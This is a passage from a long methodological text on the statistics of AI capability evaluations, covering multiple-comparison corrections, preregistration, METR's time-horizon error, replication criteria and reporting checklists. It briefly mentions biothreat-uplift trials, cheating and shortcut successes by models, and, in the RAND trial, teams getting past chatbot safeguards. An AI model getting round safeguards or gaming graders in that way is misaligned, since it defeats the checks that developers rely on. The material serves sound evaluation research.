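| Four impossible tasks | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| 16 refused tasks | 12 of 24 | 50% |
| Both | 12 of 20 | 60% |

If it chooses after seeing all four, it can put the model on either side of its own threshold.

Evaluators also have to choose the outcome measure (such as pass@1, pass@5 or average steps), the statistical model that turns raw results into an estimate, and a correction for multiple comparisons. If they ran the whole evaluation more than once, they have to decide which run to report.

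### How flexible analysis misleads

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn called these choices "researcher degrees of freedom" in *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), and showed how much harm they can do by using real data to support an impossible claim. They played students either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, and found that the Beatles song made students almost a year and a half younger (p = 0.04). They had also tried a third song and left it out, checked the results repeatedly while collecting data, and adjusted for the ages of the students' fathers. Without that adjustment, the difference was not significant. In simulations with no real effect, four such choices together raised the chance of a false positive from 5% to 61%.

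*The Garden of Forking Paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) explains that researchers can mislead themselves even if they analyse the data only once, because their choice of analysis may depend on what the data happened to look like. For example, an evaluator might notice that five failed runs ended in slow server responses, and reasonably exclude them. If the score had been higher, they might never have looked for slow responses.

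The risk also grows with the number of tests. If a model gives people no help at all, and an evaluator runs 20 independent tests with a 5% false alarm rate each, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each of the 20 results then has to reach p < 0.0025, and the chance of any false alarm stays below 5%. But the stricter threshold also makes real effects harder to detect. Missing an effect is more serious in a dangerous capability evaluation than in most of psychology, because instead of delaying a discovery, it could lead a developer to release a dangerous model without safeguards.

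### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

A dispute about this correction followed one of the first large trials of whether AI helps people plan biological attacks. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half only the internet. The experts with GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions.

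Each participant did five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, from coming up with an idea to releasing the agent. Graders scored the answers for accuracy, completeness and innovation without knowing which came from people with GPT-4. OpenAI also measured how long each task took and how difficult participants found it.

With GPT-4, average accuracy on a ten-point scale was 0.88 points higher for experts and 0.25 higher for students. Completeness was 0.82 points higher for experts and 0.41 higher for students. OpenAI made 50 comparisons between the groups, covering five measures, five tasks and two kinds of participant. After a Bonferroni correction, none of the differences was significant. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, but acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it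 had tested only that difference and made no correction.

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued that OpenAI should not have used the correction. In his view, the correction is appropriate when researchers search through many unrelated measures with no clear hypothesis. He thought this trial needed only one test because it had one obvious question, whether access to a language model makes people more accurate. He called the result the opposite of p-hacking (trying many tests to find a significant one) because an unnecessary correction had hidden an effect.

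The size of the trial made the correction especially costly. Suppose GPT-4 really raised scores by half a standard deviation, which is half the typical spread between people. With 25 people in each group, the chance of detecting this in a one-sided test would depend on the threshold as follows:

| Threshold for p | Chance of detecting the effect |
|---|---|
| 0.001 (5% divided by 50 comparisons) | 8% |
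| 0.05 | 54% |
| 0.20 | 82% |

With the strictest threshold, the trial would miss a real effect of this size more than nine times out of ten. The Bonferroni correction is also stricter than necessary when measures are related, as accuracy and completeness probably are.

Marcus's argument about the main question is good, but some of his other evidence is weaker. On each of the five tasks, more experts reached an accuracy score of 8 with GPT-4 than without it, which Marcus compares to getting five tails in a row, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to include better biologists, all five results would tend to favour it. Marcus also highlights one task in which four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score, compared with one of 25 without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in favour of GPT-4 about 17% of the time (by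 Fisher's exact test), and Marcus chose this task after seeing the results.

The same problem affects the choice of total accuracy as the single test. It is a natural choice, but OpenAI did not name a primary outcome in its report, and a critic who had seen higher completeness scores could have argued for completeness instead. Marcus's own proposal would solve this by repeating the trial with more experts and one preregistered test, without a correction.

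Neither analysis supports the words "at most". A non-significant result does not set an upper limit on an effect, especially in a small trial. To claim that the uplift was mild at most, OpenAI would have needed to decide how large an uplift would be worrying and show that its confidence interval excluded an uplift of that size. OpenAI acknowledged that nobody knew where to set such a limit. It also noted that standard statistical methods mainly guard against false positives, while false negatives may do more harm in this field. An evaluator who agrees could use a significance threshold such as 0.20 as an early warning, provided they choose it before seeing the data.

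Significance tests are also only as informative as the scores they use. Walsh (2024) points out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that people who missed an early step in OpenAI's trial got no credit for correct later steps. Someone who made one early mistake could therefore score about the same as someone who got everything wrong, and the average score might not reflect any help GPT-4 gave with the later steps.

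### A trial with a registered plan

Preregistration means publishing a study's hypotheses, design and planned analysis before collecting the data. Readers can then tell which results test a prediction and which the researchers noticed afterwards.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, used this approach in a much longer trial. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory to complete five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

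The researchers registered the trial before it began. The one primary outcome was completing the three core tasks of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. They registered the detailed analysis plan after the trial started, but before the analysts learned who had used AI. The staff who assessed the samples also didn't know who had used AI.

This secrecy also made it safer to change the plan. After the trial, Hong and colleagues lowered the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original level, because the supplies they had provided made the original target unrealistic. They did not yet know which group each sample came from, so they could not have chosen the new level to favour one group.

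Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks, so the primary outcome showed no sign of a benefit (P = 0.759). Because Hong and colleagues had a single primary outcome, they did not need the kind of correction that caused the dispute about GPT-4. But preregistration could not make up for so few successes. They had chosen the trial's size assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. With only 6.6% succeeding without AI, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates was 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

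The cell culture task shows how much exclusions can matter:

| Participants included | With AI | Without AI | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 153 | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| The 128 who met the attendance rule | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

Someone free to choose the analysis after seeing the results could report either a significant benefit or none. Analysing all participants is usually safer, because AI access could influence who drops out. Analysing the smaller group gives a better idea of how much AI helps people who persist. Hong and colleagues report both, so readers can see that significance depends on the choice. Correcting for the four tasks they tested as secondary outcomes would lower the significance threshold to 0.0125, and neither result would be significant.

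Hong and colleagues also found that people with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner (P = 0.02), and they write in the discussion that AI improved performance on this task. This is reasonable evidence, but weaker than a positive primary outcome would have been, because the study tested several tasks and used several measures.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is probably more informative than the primary outcome, because it uses much more of the data. But they label the analysis as post hoc, so it is more useful as a starting point for a new trial than as a final answer. Another team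 could now register the combined estimate as its primary outcome.

Registered reports go a step further, because a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data and promises to publish the study whatever the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that 96% of ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports. The gap suggests that ordinary publication filters out many negative results, though some of it may arise because researchers use registered reports for riskier ideas.

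AI evaluators rarely have time for a journal's review, but they can follow the same principle. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers preregistration best practice and recommends reviewing and approving the experiments and draft reports of the results before starting work with the model. If the draft left blanks for the numbers, a developer would have to decide what it would conclude from a score of 30% or 60% before it had a reason to prefer either.

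The plan for the 40 cyber tasks could fit on a page. Under it, the developer might count refusals as failures in the main score but also report the score without them, and remove a task only if two reviewers who don't know the model's result agree that it is impossible. The plan would also name pass@5 as the measure to compare with the threshold and commit the developer to reporting the first complete set of runs.

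### METR's mistake and the value of open code

An evaluator can still make errors when carrying out a plan. METR publishes the data and code behind its time horizons, so outsiders can check how it gets from individual runs to an estimate. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the analysis.

The code was meant to find the values of h (the 50% time horizon) and β (the steepness of the curve) that best fit a model's successes and failures. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that it instead maximised

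10 × (fit to the data) − β²

Statisticians often add a penalty like β² to stop a curve from fitting noise, which is called regularisation. Here the penalty made all the curves too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, which makes the horizon too long. Suppose a model solves 80% of three-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is 12 hours if β is 1 and 14 hours if β is 0.9. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it has little data to correct a curve that falls too slowly.

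Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Weaker models' estimates had generally been too low, as had the 80% horizons of most models. The corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 11 hours 59 minutes, so the earlier one was at most about 15 hours.

In its explanation, METR does not say who found the mistake or how, so the case is not evidence that outsiders who have the code will find errors, though they could at least confirm this one and measure its effect. The case also shows a limit of reproduction, because anyone who ran METR's code on METR's data would have obtained the published figures, including the mistake. To find it, they would have had to read the code closely or write their own analysis and investigate why the results differed.

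One outside analyst did write a new analysis. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* replaces METR's approach with a model in which tasks that take people equally long can differ in difficulty for AI. In this model, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long. The analyst then fitted four possible trends in AI ability, which matched the data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

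The analysis also showed that the 80% horizon is ambiguous. It could mean the task length at which a model solves a task of average difficulty 80% of the time, or the length at which it solves 80% of all tasks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first definition gave about 21 minutes and the second about 0.8 minutes, while METR had reported around 15 minutes. A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar statistical model had given 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. The statistician suspected that the two analyses differed partly because one included tasks whose human completion times were guesses.

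Such ambiguities can arise because an evaluator never expected a measure to become important. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) calls the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought". METR kept its simple two-parameter curve partly because it was easy to understand, and partly because METR had too few tasks to fit a much more complex one. As a side effect, better performance on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon by making the whole curve shallower.

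### Reporting many reasonable analyses

If several analyses are equally reasonable, evaluators can run all of them. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) called this a multiverse analysis in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. The researcher lists the reasonable options for each choice in the analysis, runs every combination, and reports the full range of results. Readers can then see whether a conclusion depends on a particular choice.

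After correcting its mistake, METR similarly compared its standard curve with 11 alternatives, including some that assume no particular shape. For Opus 4.6, the longest estimate of the 50% horizon was about 1.5 times the shortest, and the longest estimate of the 80% horizon was about twice the shortest. Most alternatives gave a shorter 50% horizon than the standard curve.

Models sometimes fail very easy tasks. The standard curve assigns such failures an extremely low probability, so fitting them makes the curve shallower. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved.

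METR also examined errors in the human times. It estimated that 80% of individual human attempts take between a third and three times a task's true length, and researchers' guesses are less accurate still. To estimate the effect, METR added more random error to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to times with no error. It combined this adjustment with different curves and sets of tasks. The results for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon were:

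| Curve | All tasks | Private tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Small chance of failure on even the easiest tasks | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min |
| Same steepness for every model | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |
| Weibull, a curve used to study survival times | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |

All eight estimates are well below the headline figure of almost 12 hours. After the adjustment, the shape of the curve hardly matters, but the choice of tasks does. But the adjustment is very uncertain. When METR added about as much error as it thought the data already contained, the effect ranged from no change to a 150% increase.

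These differences are large compared with the mistake METR corrected, but small compared with the uncertainty from having so few long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee on Planned Obsolescence, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Six of the eight estimates in the table are inside this interval, near its lower end, and the other two are just below it. Someone using the horizon to argue that a model is dangerous should therefore check that the argument still works at five or six hours.

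A multiverse analysis still depends on one team's judgement of which analyses are reasonable. In a many-analyst study, several teams independently analyse the same data. In the best-known example, *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect. The 29 estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players to almost three times the odds.

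The exchange about METR's 80% horizons was a small, unplanned version of such a study. A developer could organise one deliberately by giving three outside teams the same transcripts before announcing its own result. This would take analysts' time but require no new runs. It would also test the decisions about cheating and refusals that analysts make before the statistical analysis.

### When the plan changes

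Researchers often have to depart from a plan, and preregistration lets readers see where they did. Starace lists the departures in the preregistered comparison of three scaffolds on GAIA:

- The models ran without their reasoning modes, because a pilot showed that the cost of reasoning was unpredictable.
- The ReAct scaffold kept its own tools, although the plan called for the same tools in every scaffold.
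- Starace renamed one scaffold because it differed too much from the METR scaffold that had inspired it.
- When a run's record grew too long, the software removed the oldest parts, but only in reruns of failed combinations.
- Only 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs finished, and half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and difficulty level were incomplete.
- Starace did not submit answers for GAIA's held-out test set, which would have helped to check whether models had memorised the public answers.

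Some of these matter more than others. Renaming a scaffold changes nothing in the data, but the different tools affect every comparison with ReAct.

Readers also need the plan to tell which figure tested the headline prediction. Starace predicted that the best and worst scaffolds would differ by at least 10 points for at least one model at Level 1, the easier level. The abstract cites a 28-point gap as confirmation, but that gap comes from Level 2 and excludes the runs that a software fault interrupted. The prediction was still correct, because Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of more than 20 points at Level 1 with or without those runs.

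A departure from the plan can also improve a study. Walsh describes a trial of AI and biological attack planning by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, in which some teams struggled to get past the chatbots' safeguards. Partway through, the researchers added a team that was highly experienced with language models, and it scored almost twice as high as the comparable teams. This suggested that the make-up of a team mattered more than access to a chatbot. RAND could not have learned this if it had kept to its original design. But it added the team in response to early results, so the finding needs to be confirmed in a new trial.

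### Planning for exploratory elicitation

Evaluators could object that they can't preregister elicitation because they don't know which prompt or scaffold will work until they have tried several. A rule against changing anything would produce the low scores that elicitation is supposed to prevent.

They can get around this by exploring on some tasks and measuring on others. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends three separate sets: two to five tasks for examining the model's behavior closely, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. Evaluators should log each change, why they made it and what effect it had. They should not look at the final set while they are tuning. The network calls tuning on the final tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. METR similarly chooses a scaffold and fixes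 spurious failures on a small "dev set" before it runs the larger test set.

Dividing the tasks this way makes the final score less precise when there are few of them. Suppose an evaluator had only 40 cyber tasks, kept ten for the final score, and ran each once. For a claim about only the tasks in the final set, the standard error would double from 5 points to 10. The network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb, and the number of tasks in each set matters more than the percentage. It may be better to write some simpler practice tasks and keep all 40 for the test, as the invented developer did.

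The plan can then specify the tuning process instead of the prompt. For example, it might require at least three weeks of tuning and let the team stop only after five changes in a row have failed to raise the practice score. This would prevent a developer from stopping early because the score was conveniently low. The plan should also allow for obvious faults. Starace's plan allowed changes to prompts for unambiguous defects. If such a fault appears only in the final test, the team can repair it, rerun every affected task and report the scores from before and after.

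How strictly a team needs to follow its plan depends on the claim. One genuine success shows that the model can do a task, even if the team departed from its plan to get it. A success rate requires following the plan more closely, because a prompt chosen for doing well on the test tasks will probably do worse on new ones. If the team finds a better prompt after the final run, it should report the new result and withdraw any claim that the model lacks a capability if the result refutes it. It should measure the new success rate on tasks it has not yet used.

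## Judging whether the repeat agrees with the original

A repeat can agree with the original by matching its score, falling on the same side of a capability threshold, ranking the models in the same order or supporting the same decision. It can easily meet some of these criteria and fail others, so the team repeating the evaluation should choose its criterion before it sees the result.

### What has to match

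Two scores agree if they differ by no more than the known sources of error would produce. This criterion suits a direct replication, but imprecise scores pass it too easily. Three successes in ten runs and six in ten are statistically compatible, even though a 60% success rate would be much more worrying than a 30% one.

A developer cares more about whether both scores fall on the same side of a threshold, but this criterion is unstable near the threshold. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from AISI, gives the example of a threshold at 25%. Few people would call a score of 24.9% harmless and one of 25.1% risky. If a model's true success rate is 48%, the threshold is 50% and two teams each measure the rate with a standard error of 5 points, their scores will fall on different sides about 45% of the time. Scores of 5% and 45% would agree under this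 criterion, even though the second is only 5 points below the threshold.

For a controlled comparison, the ranking matters most. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates the reliability of rankings on 22 agent benchmarks, using a coefficient that is 1 if the observed differences are all real and 0 if they are all noise. On the nine benchmarks from one leaderboard, reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the underlying models. A ranking of complete systems will therefore probably hold on new tasks of the same kind, while a ranking of models may change with a new scaffold. The scores themselves were less reliable than the rankings on every benchmark, which is a problem for claims about thresholds because they depend on the scores.

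Decisions can agree even when scores are far apart. How METR treated cheating changed its time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol more than twentyfold but did not affect its conclusion about the model. Decisions can also differ when both scores are below the threshold. A developer with a threshold of 50% and a required margin of 10 percentage points would release a model that scores 30% but hold back one that scores 45%.

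### Why replication projects got several answers

Psychologists usually judge a repeat by whether it finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. *An open investigation of the reproducibility of cancer biology research* points out that a repeat with p = 0.06 fails this test but may still be indistinguishable from the original. Suppose an evaluation finds that model A beats model B by 10 points (standard error 4), and a repeat finds 8 points (standard error 4.3). The repeat just misses significance, but the two estimates differ by only 2 points (standard error 5.9).

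*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports success rates from 29% to 75% for the large social science project, depending on the test used. The highest rate, 75%, is the share of papers that still showed an effect when the original and the repeat were combined into one estimate. The project had selected only positive results, so the originals pushed the combined estimates towards success. The lowest, 29%, is the share for which the repeat's 95% confidence interval contained the original effect. A repeat can fail that test by finding a larger effect than the original.

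A repeat can also fail this test because its interval is narrow. Cheng, Li and Liu (2018), in *Limited Usefulness of Capture Procedure and Capture Percentage for Evaluating Reproducibility*, warn that a repeat can fail even when the true effects are identical and only the sample sizes differ. In the invented example with 40 cyber tasks, the original score of 30% has a standard error of 5 points. If an outside team made 100 runs per task and got 33%, its interval would run from 32% to 34% and exclude the original score, even though the original could easily be 3 points off.

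A prediction interval avoids this problem by including both errors:

original score ± 1.96 × √(SE_original² + SE_repeat²)

Here the range that counts as agreement is 20% to 40%, so a result of 33% agrees. Van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) tested several criteria under conditions typical of the social science project in *Evaluation of replication success*. They concluded that one original and one repeat often contain too little information for a definite answer. When the question is whether two effects are the same size, a large repeat can't make up for a small original. With 40 tasks and one original run per task, the difference would still have a standard error of 5 percentage points even if the outside team did unlimited runs.

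The criteria often give different verdicts on the same effect. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* applied three of them to 97 positive effects. Thirteen effects met all three criteria and 40 met none, so the verdict on the other 44 depended on the choice of criterion.

Claims that an effect is absent need particular care. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* notes that one replication project called statistical significance "especially dubious" as a criterion for replication when the original study had found no effect. OpenAI's small trial of GPT-4 raised the same problem.

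An equivalence test is better because it checks whether the data rule out a difference that the team decided in advance was large enough to matter. This takes a lot of data, and van Aert and colleagues recommend it only when both studies are large. If both teams in the 40-task example scored 30%, with one run per task in the original and five in the repeat, they could rule out a 10-point difference but not a 5-point one.

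Luettgau and colleagues propose a looser rule, under which two results are equivalent if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. This rule is too lenient when data are scarce. In the example, the original score of 30% has an interval from 20% to 40%, so a very precise repeat at 38% would count as equivalent.

### Is 45% compatible with 30%?

Suppose an outside team tests the same model on the same 40 tasks, with the same token budget and grader but a different scaffold. It makes five runs per task and records 90 successes in 200 runs, or 45%. The developer had made one run per task and got 30%. Because the tasks are the same, only the randomness of the runs contributes to the sampling error:

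standard error of the difference = √(5.0² + 2.2²) ≈ 5.5 points

The 15-point gap is 2.7 times the standard error of the difference. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, only about 0.6% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the model is as consistent as in the earlier example, where it failed the same half of the tasks every time. If every task were equally hard for it, the standard error would be 8.1 points and the probability about 6%. The outside team can use its repeated runs to check how consistent the model is.

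The calculation shows that the model does better in the new scaffold. It doesn't show that either team made a mistake, because different scaffolds normally give different scores. If the choice of scaffold adds a standard deviation of 8 points to each result, then

standard deviation of the difference = √(5.5² + 8² + 8²) ≈ 12.6 points

A gap of 15 points is then quite ordinary. The conclusion depends heavily on the assumed 8 points:

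| Standard deviation between scaffolds (points) | Standard deviation of the difference (points) | Chance of a gap of 15 points or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 6.9 | 3% |
| 8 | 12.6 | 23% |
| 15 | 21.9 | 49% |

The evidence on scaffolds fits any row from the second to the last. The gaps that Yao and colleagues found between the best and worst of seven scaffolds imply a standard deviation of roughly 2 to 4 points for nine of their models and 15 for the tenth. Starace's gaps on the harder GAIA questions imply about 4 to 17 points. Both ranges include some random variation between runs.

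The calculation also treats the two scaffolds as independent random picks from the same population of reasonable scaffolds, which would be wrong if the outside team had tried ten and reported only the best.

### What is left of the claim that the model is below 50%

The narrowest version of the claim still holds: with one attempt per task, the model solves fewer than half of these tasks in either scaffold. The 95% interval for the new score runs from 41% to 49%, and the score's margin below 50% has shrunk from 20 points to about 5.

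The developer needed the broader claim that no scaffold within the relevant attackers' reach would get the model to 50%. Neither score refutes that claim, but together they make it hard to defend. If the standard deviation between scaffolds is 8 points, the two results suggest an average of about 38% across all such scaffolds. There is then about a 13% chance that a third scaffold's true success rate would be above 50%, and nearly a 40% chance that at least one of five more would be. Attackers who tune their scaffolds would get higher success rates than scaffolds picked at random.

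If the threshold is meant to cover attackers who can try five times, the claim almost certainly fails. It holds only if the model solved fewer than 20 tasks at least once in five runs. All 90 successes would then have to come from at most 19 tasks, so the model would have solved each of them in at least 4.7 of five runs on average, which is much more consistent than it was in the original example.

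### Estimating the variation instead of assuming it

With enough data, a multilevel model can estimate the variation between scaffolds. A multilevel model (also called a hierarchical or mixed model) is a statistical model that divides the variation in results among several sources. For agent evaluations, it might take the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = average + model + task + scaffold + interactions

Here p is the chance that a run succeeds. The interaction terms allow for effects such as a scaffold helping only one model or only certain tasks. The analysis estimates how much each term varies, and the randomness of individual runs accounts for the remaining variation.

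Multilevel models also use results from all the tasks to improve the estimate for each one, which statisticians call partial pooling. In the 40-task example, an AI model that succeeds in its only run at a task probably doesn't have a 100% success rate there. Given the average success rate and the spread between tasks, a multilevel model would estimate 67%. It would estimate 14% if the AI model had failed its only run, and about 89% if it had succeeded in five runs out of five.

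In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) examined this approach using 22 language models and three question sets. They show that multilevel models can estimate accuracy on the wider population of similar questions more precisely than simple averages do, but they require more assumptions about the data. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, some pairs of language models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population.

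Splitting the variation can also show how to improve a test. NIST describes two groups of questions on which a set of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, the models were more consistent on each question, but their performance varied more between questions. On questions about the validity of logical arguments, the reverse was true. An evaluator would therefore gain more from adding table problems than from repeating them, but more from repeating the logic questions than from adding new ones.

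NIST's three question sets don't involve agents, so they can't show how much scaffolds matter. HiBayES covers agents too, and its software reads logs from Inspect, AISI's evaluation software. Luettgau and colleagues tried the method on 11,650 results from four models on GAIA, with about ten runs per task. On most tasks, the models either passed or failed every time. A statistical model that gave each task its own success rate, drawn from a shared distribution, fitted these data better than one that did not.

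Resampling is an alternative to multilevel models. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends resampling the results at every level, including tasks and configurations, because resampling only the runs greatly understates the uncertainty. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that multilevel models' estimates of how much reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from a method that resamples whole groups.

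### What these models need

To separate the sources of variation, an evaluator needs the result of every run, labelled with its task, model and scaffold. The data also have to overlap across models and scaffolds. If one developer's models run only in Claude Code and another's only in Codex, the evaluator can't tell whether a difference comes from the models or the scaffolds. The evaluator also needs repeated runs of the same model and scaffold on the same task, to separate run-to-run noise from the effects of particular combinations of task, model and scaffold. Hardy and colleagues found that published results rarely include repeated runs.

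The most serious shortage is of scaffolds. Each of the nine leaderboard benchmarks had only two or three. Hardy and colleagues estimated how closely two scaffolds would agree on the ranking of models, again on a scale from 0 to 1, but with so few scaffolds the estimates were very imprecise. For Online-Mind2Web, a web browsing test, the estimate was 0.15, with a 95% interval from almost zero to 0.58.

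More tasks don't solve this problem. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models can rise only to

V_model / (V_model + V_model×scaffold / number of scaffolds)

where V_model is the variance due to lasting differences between models, and V_model×scaffold is the variance due to scaffolds suiting some models better than others. If the two variances are equal and there are two scaffolds, reliability can't exceed 0.67. Online-Mind2Web already has 300 tasks, and adding infinitely many would raise its reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153.

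The 40-task example is in the same position if only two scaffolds have been scored. Scores of 30% and 45% have a standard deviation of 10.6 points. Even ignoring the noise in each score, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation between scaffolds starts at about 5 points and has no useful upper limit. With three scaffolds, the upper limit would be about six times the estimated standard deviation, and with ten, less than twice.

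A Bayesian model like HiBayES will still produce an answer, because it starts with a prior, an assumption about how large the variation is likely to be. In one example, Luettgau and colleagues use a prior that treats the variation between subject areas as probably small. They had thousands of questions, so the data could easily outweigh the prior. If an analyst used the same prior for two scaffolds, it would set the chance that the standard deviation was as large as 8 points at less than one in a thousand. The analyst should therefore try several priors and report how much the answer changes.

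### Tracing a disagreement

When two results disagree, it makes sense to start with the cheapest checks:

1. **Recompute.** Each team recalculates the other's score from the individual results. They check that both counted the same tasks and treated refusals and interrupted runs alike. They should also compare results task by task, because Hardy and colleagues found that a scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without improving its overall score.
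2. **Regrade.** One set of graders scores both teams' transcripts without knowing which team produced them. If a model does the grading, the teams should also report how often people disagree with it, as Seah and colleagues did in the international joint testing exercise. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* describes a statistical framework that estimates a grader's reliability as part of the main analysis.
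3. **Rerun.** The outside team runs the original setup again, with more runs if the original had few. If it can't reproduce the original score, the cause may be chance, a different version of the model or an undocumented setting. This step is impossible if the developer has withdrawn the model.
4. **Change one setting at a time.** Starting from the original setup, the team switches a single prompt, tool or limit to the new version and measures the score again.

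In the 40-task example, suppose that recomputing changes nothing. Regrading then shows that the developer's grader rejected two correct answers because of their format, and that four of the outside team's 90 successes were shortcuts. The developer's score becomes 35% and the outside team's becomes 43%, so grading explains almost half the original gap. The outside team then makes five runs per task with the developer's scaffold and gets 33%, 10 points below its regraded score. That difference has a standard error of 3.2 points, so it is probably real.

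The two scaffolds differ in their prompts, their tools and how much of a long output the model sees. When the team changes these one at a time in the developer's scaffold, the score is 33% with the new prompt, 41% with the new tools and 34% with the longer outputs. The tools probably explain most of the difference. To check, the team can put the old tools into the new scaffold and see whether the score falls by a similar amount. The fall may be different, because the effect of one setting can depend on the others, as METR found when it changed both its software and its tasks.

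Each of these tests takes 200 runs, which is too few to trace small effects. Reliably detecting a 3-point effect would take about 1,760 runs per setup. If the developer only needs to know whether attackers could push the model past 50%, it would do better to use those runs to try stronger scaffolds.

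## What an evaluation report has to document

An outsider can check a score only if the evaluator kept the right records. To recompute a result, they need the outcome of every run, and to find out why two scaffolds gave different scores, they need the prompts and tools used in both. Evaluators can start from the list of records that medical researchers have had for clinical trials since 1996.

### How a checklist worked in medicine

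The medical list is called CONSORT. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) published the current version in *CONSORT 2025 statement* after surveying more than 300 statisticians, trial researchers, doctors, journal editors and patient representatives. This version has 30 items and a diagram showing how many participants entered the trial, dropped out and finished.

Much of the list carries over to AI evaluations. A trial report has to describe the treatment in enough detail for others to replicate it, and how staff actually delivered it. The equivalent for an AI model is the prompts, scaffold and token budget, along with evidence that settings such as the reasoning level took effect. Trial researchers must also define their outcomes, explain how they chose the number of participants, and give reasons for exclusions and for important changes to the plan. The 2025 version added an item on where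 readers can find the data and statistical code.

CONSORT's effect on the quality of trial reports is less certain. In *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) combined 50 earlier evaluations covering 16,604 trials to compare reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT with reports in journals that did not, using 27 measures of completeness. Endorsing journals did better on 25 of them, but only five differences were significant at the 1% level. For example, their reports were 81% more likely to explain properly how the researchers hid the next participant's treatment from the staff enrolling people.

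Endorsing CONSORT made no visible difference to how well journals' trial reports described the treatment, which is the information someone repeating the trial needs most. The ratio between endorsing and non-endorsing journals was 1.00, with a 99% confidence interval of 0.95 to 1.05. None of the evaluations assigned journals at random, so the journals that endorsed CONSORT may already have been more careful. Three of the five members of Turner's team had led the development of CONSORT.

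Many reports are still incomplete. *Poor reporting quality of randomized controlled trials comparing treatments of COVID-19* found that 127 publications followed 52.4% of the checklist on average, ranging from 8.6% to 86.1%. Nearly all stated their objectives, but only four adequately described who carried out the randomisation and how.

Some journals have run experiments to find out what helps:

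- **Asking authors for a checklist:** *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* covers 1,689 manuscripts submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE* in 2015. The journal asked half the authors, chosen at random, to complete ARRIVE, a checklist for animal research. No manuscript in either group met every requirement. That was a demanding test, since a paper with a 99% chance of meeting each of the 108 items would meet them all only about a third of the time. But when the researchers looked at the checklist's parts separately, only the description of how the animals were kept had improved, from 52.1% to 74.1% of manuscripts.
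- **Reminding peer reviewers:** In *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, articles adequately reported 69.3% of the most important CONSORT items when journals reminded the reviewers about them and 66.6% when they did not, which is no clear effect.
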